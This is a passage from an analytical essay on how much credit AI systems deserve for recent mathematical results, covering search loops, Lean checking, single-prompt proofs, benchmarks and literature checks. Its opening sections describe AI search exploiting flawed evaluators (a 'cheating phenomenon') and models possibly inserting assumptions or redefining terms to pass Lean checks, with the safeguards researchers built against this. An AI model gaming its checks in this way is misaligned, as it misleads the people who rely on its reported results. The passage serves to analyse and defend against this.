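The formula above treats f as fixed, but a search loop can raise it. If one program scores high through a flaw in the evaluator, the loop makes altered copies of it, and much of the population may soon use the same flaw. Georgiev and colleagues saw this often enough to call it a "cheating phenomenon".

One of their problems asks whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. They used AlphaEvolve to look for a polygon without such a corner, and the natural score is how nearly equal the four distances are. A program can make them almost equal by putting several corners in nearly the same place, which doesn't help answer the question. AlphaEvolve tried both this and moving corners very far apart.

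The researchers changed the score to prevent both tricks. They scaled every polygon to the same overall width and divided the error by the square of its shortest side, so a shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million. Under the old score, they could have mistaken a polygon with crowded corners for a discovery. With the new one, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner was equidistant from three others, which mathematicians had already achieved, but none in which every corner was equidistant from four.

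Other flaws came from checking a condition at only some points. For example, a scoring program might test whether a function is positive at 1,000 points, and the search can then find a function that dips below zero between them. In the cylinder problem, nearly parallel cylinders can meet very far away, where rounding errors are large, so the researchers required all contacts to lie inside a box with sides of length 100.

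Closing a loophole can also exclude valid solutions. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish a point exactly on a line from one very close to it. Georgiev and colleagues therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. That made the check exact, but some arrangements don't meet these restrictions, so AlphaEvolve could no longer find them.

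People made all these repairs, and an account of credit should include that work. *ThetaEvolve* states that people have to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand for each problem. A flawed evaluator does more lasting damage when its scores are also used to train the model, because the model may learn to exploit the flaw and do the same on other problems.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

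A different weakness of formal checkers is that they can only check the statement they receive. Problem 125 on the Erdős list concerns sums of two numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The question is whether the set of all such sums has positive density, but "density" can mean several things.

The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. Some sets have no natural density because this fraction never approaches a single value. For example, numbers with an odd number of decimal digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 999, 9% of those up to 9,999, and 91% again up to 99,999. The lower density is the smallest value to which the fraction keeps returning, about 9% here, and the upper density is the largest, about 91%. Someone could therefore prove that this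 set has no positive natural density, because it has no natural density, even though its lower density is positive.

The first Lean versions of problem 125 and of part (i) of problem 741 used natural density, so AlphaProof Nexus's first proofs were valid but did not answer the intended questions. The agent also solved the corrected versions, which used lower density in problem 125 and upper density in problem 741. If it had failed on them, a list of machine-checked results could have included two problems that were still open.

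Some standard tests also contained faulty statements. Hubert and colleagues had to correct problems in one popular collection because the assumptions within a problem contradicted each other. A prover can derive anything from contradictory assumptions, so solving such a problem is no evidence of mathematical ability. The same kind of mistake did little harm in AlphaProof's training, where a wrongly translated problem could still serve as an exercise.

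Researchers can catch some of these errors automatically. For the conjectures about integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues made their agent first prove that the Lean definition of each sequence gives the right opening terms. This can expose a wrong definition, but people still have to check that the conjecture about the sequence is stated correctly.

The software around Lean also needs care, because a model could try to add a convenient assumption or redefine a term. Adamczewski's set-up compiles each proof outside the model's workspace, compares its statement with a protected copy, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. When he rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program, the number of resolved conjectures still fell from 147 to 144. The second program rejected proofs of five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that the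 first program had rejected only because that program ran out of resources.

### What a perfect checker supplies

If the formal statement is the intended one and the checker never makes a mistake, the checker makes the final proof certain and separates the correct attempt from the wrong ones. It doesn't supply any candidates. Random typing would almost never produce a proof that Lean accepts, so some other part of the process has to propose something close to right.

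On a sample of 100 conjectures, Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 29% and Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%. Both had the same Lean check and a budget of $200 each, so the checker can't explain the difference. The gold-level olympiad proofs of 2025 show that a model can find hard proofs without a formal checker, although people then had to grade them.

The more often the model is right, the less credit the checker deserves for selection. If the first attempt is always correct, the checker has nothing to select, but mathematicians still need it, or a careful reader, to know that the proof is right.

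## Judging results obtained from a single prompt

The experiments described so far depended on a scaffold whose parts someone could remove or replace. In 2026 AI companies began to report proofs that a model had written in response to a single prompt, without a separate search loop. The model may not deserve all the credit for these proofs, even though there is no obvious part to remove or replace. One response can include hours of trial and error, and the company may have sent similar prompts about thousands of other problems.

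### The unit distance problem

Mathematicians have examined one such case closely. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős found a better way to use the grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, so he looked for numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Counting every direction, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the whole grid turns that distance into 1. Since 65 = 5 × 13, multiplying by another suitable prime, 17, gives 1,105 and doubles the neighbours to 32. But the grid then needs about 17 times as many points to fit the longer distance. The primes keep getting larger, so each doubling multiplies the number of points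 needed by more than the last. The number of pairs at distance 1 grows only like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and offered $500 for a proof or disproof. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

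The construction replaces the grid with points from number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, it works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a suitable number field of degree 2f. Each of its numbers corresponds to a list of f complex coordinates, and certain of these numbers form a regular lattice in a space with f complex dimensions.
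2. Keep the lattice points whose coordinates are all below a fixed size. There are at most A^f of them, for some constant A.
3. Find lattice points with absolute value 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of these to another point moves each coordinate by exactly 1. If there are enough of them, they connect at least B^f pairs of the chosen points, where B is larger than A.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each point. A complex number is a point in the plane, so the result is a flat set of points, and the pairs are still exactly 1 apart.

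If A were 100 and B were 110, n points would have at least about n^1.02 pairs, because log 110 / log 100 is about 1.02. This exponent stays the same as f grows, unlike the one in Erdős's construction.

It is hard to find fields of higher and higher degree without making A larger or B smaller. Erdős had in effect used more and more primes with a single field, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and changed the field. A theory that Golod and Shafarevich developed in the 1960s supplies an infinite sequence of suitable fields. Number theorists knew the theory well, but few had expected it to matter for distances in the plane.

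Mathematicians soon improved the proof. The original did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin showed that 0.014 works. He also noticed that a single prime is enough, whereas the model had used several and had to balance them carefully. That helped Alon and colleagues shorten the argument to a few pages, although their simple version gives an extra exponent of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, notes that the original proof was completely valid but people had improved it significantly.

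### How the model found the disproof

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics, built a scaffold to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

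The model still searched, but it did so in its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, reports that the model tried a vast number of ideas from many areas of mathematics and quickly dropped most of them. When it reached the crucial idea, it worked towards the proof quite methodically. It spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. If the prompt did not favour a disproof over a proof, the model also deserves credit for that choice.

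Sawin explains why people could have missed the construction. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick another field and use more primes, but every field gives the same bound as before, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree and failed. He had thought of letting the degree increase but found the idea daunting. A search loop that scored fields one at a time would probably have failed too, because no single field improves the bound.

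Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the mathematicians, thinks the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one a month earlier. She adds that no one had a particular reason to assemble such a group. On her account, the model contributed partly by spending effort on an approach that people had the skill but not the motivation to follow. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* makes a similar point, that few people would follow such a tedious path without some hint of success.

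After checking the proof, OpenAI charted how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. These new attempts can show whether the first success was a fluke, but they cover only one problem, which OpenAI picked because its model had already solved it. The announcement does not say how many problems were in the original collection or how many false proofs the model wrote for the others. Wood warns that without this context it is easy to draw the wrong conclusions.

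Shurui Liu writes that Anthropic reported an independent, slightly weaker disproof by Claude Mythos within days of OpenAI's. This suggests that the discovery didn't depend on something unique to OpenAI's model. The second disproof is less useful for estimating the chance of success, because anyone who chose the problem after 20 May knew that the conjecture was false.

### The Jacobian counterexample and the August results

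Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and presented it in July. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the map. The determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Alpöge's degree-7 map of three-dimensional space has a constant nonzero determinant but sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open.

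Checking a counterexample like this is easy compared with finding it, since one only has to calculate the determinant and substitute two points. Liu notes that others verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day, so nearly all the credit belongs to whoever or whatever found the map. But "using Claude" could mean one prompt or weeks of joint work, and one can't tell which from the map itself.

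In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call this result, the unit distance disproof and a set of ten results from August impressive demonstrations, but not a systematic study. Drawing partly on a lecture by Terence Tao, they say such announcements often leave out the failures, the costs, the amount of human guidance, how much of the solution was already in the literature, and how other models would do on the same problems.

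The reported cost of OpenAI's August results, published in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, is ambiguous by a factor of ten. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's statement that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. Scientific American reported this as the total for all ten, while the programmer Simon Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each.

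Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried and failed to solve. A social media post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an unconfirmed report that about 500 were tried. If so, and if the failures cost as much on average as the successes, the true cost per result was 50 times the published figure. People also worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts before the model formalized the proofs in Lean, so the $2,000 covers only part of the work.

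### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In September, by contrast, OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents for a proof about the equations of fluid flow.

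The success rate was therefore about 9% of the problems tried, or about 6% counting only full solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service at the time. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this is 1 to 20 million tokens, costing between $100 and $1,000. Failed attempts may have used more or less computation. If they also averaged three hours, the whole project used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 32 hours for each of the 372 results.

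Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the release's 372 results, or 21%. Most of the others prove general statements, for which trying examples isn't enough. The release therefore does not fit the view that AI systems succeed mostly by finding counterexamples through luck. Gowers had written in May that he could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, without deep insight, though he did not claim this had happened.

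OpenAI says it did not use the standard procedure for the most famous theorem in the release, which is also one of the most important results. The average of three hours therefore does not indicate how long this one took. The theorem concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they are all on the centre line, at 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8.

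Checking continued after publication. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs by 10 October, but nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers had Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking agent from his own group of collaborators, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Many such mistakes can be repaired, as the 14 revisions suggest, but they can also affect other results that depend on them. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results in the release.

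OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. Those ten also came with summaries, not full records, of the model's reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objects that outsiders know nothing about the model's architecture or training, or about whether it wrote proofs in one go or revised them repeatedly with feedback from Lean. He also complains that the failure rate is unknown, but the figure of 4,000 problems gives at least a rough idea of it. His other objections matter for credit, because if the model used feedback from Lean during the search, Lean helped guide the search as well as check the final proofs.

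### The November proofs

The November results were more famous, but "one prompt" is a poor description of at least one of them. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found while working with Claude. Liu describes the proof as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Lean establishes that the theorem is true, but the formalization contains no record of whether Alpöge or Claude proposed the main idea, so dividing the credit would require the conversations between them.

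On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The theorem implies that no formula-like procedure with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, which resembles the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the proofs, both of which have Lean versions, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The two releases are a natural replacement test, since two companies reached the same theorem on the same day, which suggests that neither company's model was indispensable.

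OpenAI's proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 came out a day later. According to Maier, many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The proof needed both a faster method and an argument that no method can do better. AlphaEvolve's search for a method with 48 multiplications could have supplied only a faster method, because a scoring program can give a better method a higher score but can't show that no better one exists.

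### FrontierMath Erdős

The best evidence about single attempts comes from a test with rules fixed in advance. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems on his website. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave five models one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

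A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Two successes could easily be luck, but Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. The table includes every success from the original test and the extra attempts.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
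|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two original successes, on problems 74 and 126, were clearly not flukes, because the model solved them in all ten attempts. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, there would have been about a 97% chance of at least one success. The model's chances therefore varied widely between problems that an expert had judged to be of similar interest, and the average success rate of 3% is a poor estimate for almost all of them.

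The extra attempts also show how much a budget can change a claim about a model. Under the fixed rules, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems for about $20,000, or $10,000 each. Solving five took over $220,000 across all attempts, or over $44,000 each. One of the extra three was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. The problem is to find how large the biggest number must be in a set of n whole numbers if all its subsets have different sums, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}. The model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about this during the original test, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the result because it cost $405.

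The model sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem essentially the same. For problems 74 and 126, the model evidently did not depend on finding one particular argument.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's public page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which used a different model and did not require a Lean proof for every result. We therefore can't tell from the higher number how much the model itself had improved.

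### What "one prompt" leaves uncounted

The phrase "one prompt" describes what a person typed. It leaves out most of what the previous sections counted. For the three best-documented cases, this is what is known:

| What needs counting | Unit distance disproof | October release | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in the chain of thought | Abridged version published | Summaries for ten results | Full transcripts of some attempts |
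| Parallel attempts | Not mentioned in the announcement | One agent for most results | One main agent, which could delegate to others |
| Tools | Not mentioned in the announcement | Use of Lean during the search unclear, according to Marcus | Lean, mathematical software and 476,000 papers |
| Training against verifiers | Not trained specifically for mathematics; no further details | Undisclosed, according to Marcus | Not examined |
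| Problems tried | A collection of unstated size | About 4,000 | 68, with every result reported |
| Checking afterwards | Outside mathematicians | Lean for under half; some errors found later | Lean for every solution |

The first row probably involves the most hidden work. Leech and colleagues estimate that an October result took 1 to 20 million tokens. If a finished proof is 20,000 tokens long, that is 50 to 1,000 times as much text, so the model could have written and rejected hundreds of drafts before giving its single answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, ARC Prize, an organization that runs reasoning tests, described o1's method as a search over chains of thought and speculated that it could backtrack at run time. Shankar's account of the unit distance proof describes something like this happening. Even a full chain of thought may not show all of the search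 because, as Gowers suggests, the model could be doing a lot more thinking behind each written step.

Parallel attempts, such as those inside Google's Deep Think, are harder to detect. An average of three hours of computation could mean one three-hour chain of reasoning or 18 ten-minute chains, and the user would see one answer either way. The difference matters for credit because each idea in a long chain can build on the failure of the last, while 18 short chains need something to choose the best answer, and that could be a separate program.

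When a model has tools, one attempt can also include many drafts. A FrontierMath Erdős attempt could last 72 hours, and the model could run Lean at any time, so it might submit one proof after Lean had rejected a thousand drafts. Adamczewski and Bloom are unusually open about this set-up, so readers know that "one attempt" means one session with a checker available.

Training is the least visible item, although in AlphaProof it replaced much of the search. OpenAI says the unit distance model isn't a specialist mathematics system, but the model may still have been trained on mathematics with checkable answers as part of a broader programme. Marcus argues that the October model could be a step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers are easy to check; a result from a single prompt is consistent with either explanation.

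People also chose the problems, sometimes a very large number of them. Daniel Litt, who helped check the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a mathematician usually has to pick a few. When AI works through a whole list, each person's choice of problem matters less, but readers need to know how long the list was.

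After the search, someone has to decide which answers are right. OpenAI published results on 372 problems and left out more than 3,600. If the model reported that it had failed on the rest, it did most of the selection and deserves credit for it. If it wrote confident proofs of all 4,000 and people or a second system picked out the good ones, they deserve most of that credit. Who did the selection matters as much as the success rate, and it can't be determined from the number of published papers.

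Understanding a correct proof is a further task. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson argues that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 results if they came to understand them. For example, Sawin's simplification of the unit distance proof came from reading the model's argument.

### Whether the search belongs to the model

The case for crediting the model is that it makes the decisions during the search. In AlphaEvolve, a program written by people chooses which earlier candidate to build on. In a chain of thought, the model decides what to try, which lines of argument are promising and when to give up. If it considers 1,000 ideas and correctly settles on one, it has supplied the 10 bits of selection that a verifier would supply in repeated sampling. People judge mathematicians in the same way. They give Tsimerman full credit for theorems he worked out with a notepad,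 and they don't think less of a proof because its author spent months on dead ends first.

The October release strengthens this case. Most results reportedly needed only one prompt. No one could have designed a separate search procedure or scoring program for each of 4,000 problems, so whatever guided the search had to work across many areas of mathematics.

The main argument against crediting the model alone is that computation contributes separately. The same model may solve a problem with three hours of thinking and fail with three minutes. The extra time costs money, and whether Problem 1 in FrontierMath Erdős counts as solved by GPT-6 Astra depends on whether the spending limit is $300 or $500. A sceptic can also argue that the model learned its search habits by training against verifiers, so crediting it alone hides the contribution of the people and programs that trained it.

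Outside scaffolds also still help, which suggests that models do not yet search as well as they could. Liu compares several models with systems that he and his collaborators developed:

| Task | Model without the system | Model with the system |
|---|---|---|
| A problem about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro wrote a wrong proof | GPT-5.5 wrote a correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A problem about matroids, which generalize the idea of linear independence | GPT-5.5 Pro found no solution | GPT-5.5 solved it in about five days |
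| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra found none, even with expert guidance | GPT-6 Astra found one in 20 hours |

The systems' developers chose which successes to report, and the scaffolded runs may have used much more computation. Even so, these results suggest that a single prompt still doesn't bring out everything a model can do.

The arguments about training and cost seem weaker than they first appear, because neither is a reason to call the search someone else's work. Training explains where an ability came from, but the resulting skill can still belong to the model, as with AlphaProof. The cost of computation is a reason to state the budget, just as a runner's time means little without the distance.

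The model therefore seems to deserve credit for search inside its own chain of thought, as long as the amount of computation is stated. The same reasoning covers an agent that decides for itself when to run Lean or start another agent, provided that the tools get credit for what they check. It doesn't cover a product that runs 100 copies of a model and uses a fixed rule to choose one answer, because that is a search loop even if the user typed only one prompt.

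On this view, the model deserves most of the credit for the central idea of the unit distance disproof, and mathematicians deserve it for the better exponent and the shorter proof. For a typical October result, the model probably deserves most of the credit for the argument, but it is still unclear who or what deserves credit for selecting correct answers.

A company could reduce the uncertainty with a fairly simple experiment: give the same model the same total number of tokens on a fixed set of problems, either as one long chain of thought or as many short ones, and count how often each approach includes a correct proof. If the short chains did as well, the long chain would be little more than repeated sampling. If the long chain solved problems that the short ones never did, the model would have to be building on its own earlier work.

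## Deciding what a result shows about generalization

A model can deserve credit for a proof without going beyond its training data, because it may have recalled the proof or a closely related one. Before claiming that the model generalized, researchers therefore need to check whether the answer was already available.

### Problems that were open in name only

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", and had made partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Thomas Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that already contained solutions to the problems. The post has since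 been deleted.

On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one. GPT-5 had therefore done only a literature search, though a useful one. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) put literature searches, rediscoveries of known results and new results in separate chapters.

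Google DeepMind's test of Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems shows how much a careful check can remove. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the number of answers left at each stage:

| Stage | Answers left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Possibly correct, according to Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Clear enough for people to mark right or wrong | 200 |
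| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős probably meant | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 5 |

Two of the remaining five are full solutions, and the other three each solve one part of a problem. (Liu's notes give the number of open problems solved as four.) The team's count was once nine, but it fell as they looked further into the literature and the intended meaning of the questions. Feng and colleagues report that this checking took longer than any other step. They also think it quite plausible that people found the remaining solutions years ago and never bothered to publish them.

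Of the other eight, five were problems whose published solutions Aletheia had located. The remaining three were apparent rediscoveries, including problem 397, the one that resembles a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test. It concerns the numbers C(2m, m), which count the ways to choose m things from 2m, and asks whether only finitely many products of such numbers are equal. Aletheia found a formula that gives a new pair of equal products for every whole number k from 3 up. For k = 3 it gives

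C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49)

The first two factors multiply to 1,400 on the left and 5,544 on the right, and C(100, 50) is exactly 3.96 times C(98, 49), so the two sides are equal. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with the proof system Aristotle, later found the same counterexample. The Chinese question may have been in both models' training data, or the formula may just be the natural answer.

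Feng and colleagues searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had taken these three solutions directly from the literature. That makes copying during the run unlikely, but it doesn't rule out recall from training. Problem 1089 is suspicious because a remark in a 1981 paper answers it, and although Aletheia never opened that paper, it mentioned the sequel many times. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism, in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution.

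The existence of an earlier solution doesn't prove that a model recalled it, either. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 281, a result that turned out to be in the literature already. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Terence Tao judged the model's proof "rather different" from earlier ones. The model may have found a new proof of a known result, which would be some evidence of generalization.

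### Earlier algorithms for 4×4 matrices

Sometimes an earlier result looks the same as a new one but solves an easier problem. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a method Winograd published in 1968 already multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, the number AlphaEvolve reached in 2025. It uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

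The left side has two multiplications and the right side has three. But a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix and b₁b₂ only the second, so a program can calculate each once and reuse it for a whole row or column of the answer. For 4×4 matrices, that makes 8 products from the first matrix, 8 from the second, and 32 mixed ones, or 48 in total. In 1970 Waksman reduced this to 46 with a method that requires division by 2. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (Rosowski, 2019) also needs 46 but doesn't require the division.

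All three methods work only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding the right side of the identity gives b₂a₂ where the left side has a₂b₂, and these are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for matrices. The methods therefore fail when each entry is itself a block of a larger matrix, which is the case that makes saving a multiplication so valuable. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks. Novikov and colleagues explain in a footnote that earlier algorithms used fewer than 49 multiplications but can't be applied recursively.

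Even with this condition, the sources disagree about who was first. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first such method for complex numbers and lists 48 multiplications as still the best known. Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier announcement of a similar method that also needs complex numbers. A literature check therefore has to compare the exact conditions of two results as well as their headline numbers.

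### The complaint about OpenAI's August results

The proof of a new theorem can also include an important step that isn't new. When OpenAI released its ten results in August 2026, the announcement initially said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians soon found that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them.

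One of these improved the limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of very many dimensions. The paper presented its use of the Mellin transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, as a new idea. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objects in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that the idea had already appeared in a 2016 paper he wrote with a co-author, which was the first result of an obvious Google search. He suggests that OpenAI may have been careless, or that its model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right citations. He was still deeply impressed by the result.

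The other result was that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. The key step of the proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI corrected the sentence about the decade without progress. It told Scientific American that it takes responsibility for ensuring that the results are correct and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians, and that it planned small updates to the paper. On 16 August Miller wrote that he still had no reply. OpenAI's statement about correctness doesn't address his complaint, because a correct result can still use someone else's idea.

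The theorems are still new, and combining known ideas can be hard, but the Mellin transform no longer counts as evidence of the model's originality. A check for originality should therefore cover the decisive steps of a proof as well as the theorem.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the overlap with earlier work as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it recombines known techniques, which can be legitimate research. They warn that experts may need a lot of time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

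The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the organizers gave the project's second set of ten problems to four AI systems. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that passed expert review. The systems can't have copied the contributors' proofs, but they may have relied on similar arguments in the literature.

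### The sceptical argument

Suppose a result passes these checks, and nobody can find the answer or its main steps in print. A sceptic can still argue as follows:

1. Each of the model's proposals may be a small edit of familiar material.
2. Selection can accumulate small edits into something unfamiliar.
3. An unfamiliar result therefore doesn't show that the model ever proposed anything unfamiliar.

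Several critics hold similar views. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that language models cannot reliably plan or check their own work, and are most useful for generating candidates that external verifiers then test. Gary Marcus has long favoured hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic programs. On that view, a success like AlphaGeometry's is evidence for the combination, but much weaker evidence about what language models can do alone.

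Davis is more concerned with range: he thinks AlphaEvolve can handle only a remarkably narrow set of problems, and he objects to a headline that called it "general-purpose". Beating records on problems where a program can score each candidate is no evidence of ability on problems that can't be scored this way. He does credit AlphaEvolve with some breadth compared with FunSearch, which Google DeepMind had applied to only four problems when it announced the system.

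The argument's logic is sound, and its second premise is clearly true. The program behind the 48-multiplication method took 15 rounds of edits. A search loop that keeps each improvement can build such a program even if every edit is ordinary and the model would almost never write them all in one attempt.

The first premise says only that the proposals *may* be small edits, so a sceptic who wants to conclude that the model did not generalize has to show that they were. Many of the edits to the matrix program were standard techniques, but one was somewhat less common. During the numerical search, the program replaced some weights with random values, a step labelled "hallucination" in its code. This resembles dropout, a common method that sets random values to zero while a neural network is learning. Whether it counts as a small edit depends on how much difference one allows, and people with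 strong views about AI may set the limit to suit them. It would be fairer to fix the limit first, and then have experts rate the edits without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

The best evidence would come from controlling what the model has seen. Jiang and colleagues describe an "AlphaZero Test" that the mathematician Peter Sarnak proposed in 2026, in which a theorem prover must decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no access to outside data or theory. The conjecture limits the size of the terms in a sequence that begins 1, −24, 252, and Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s using a large body of algebraic geometry. A prover that succeeded without that theory would have had to build much of it or find another way, so its success could not be explained by small changes to memorized proofs. Failure would show much less, because very few people could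 pass such a test either.

The argument is also weaker when the model does all the selecting. The unit distance disproof came from a single response, so the model chose which of its own ideas to develop. A sceptic can still say that each idea was a small edit, but the model also selected the ones that turned those edits into something unfamiliar.

### Three replies

Defenders can answer that selection only works on candidates that something has proposed. Liu makes a similar point about systems such as AlphaGeometry and AlphaEvolve, in which a learned model decides what to try next. He calls this "a form of intuition" and says it makes it feasible to do searches that brute force could not finish. The experiments with weaker proposers support him, since random changes never produced FunSearch's full-size set and two smaller models solved none of the nine Erdős problems.

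This reply refutes the view that selection deserves all the credit, but not the sceptical argument, because a proposal can be indispensable and still be familiar. Liu adds that these systems still resemble brute force in searching a narrow space that was fixed in advance. To show that the model generalized, a defender would need to show that experts who knew the literature would have been unlikely to think of a particular proposal.

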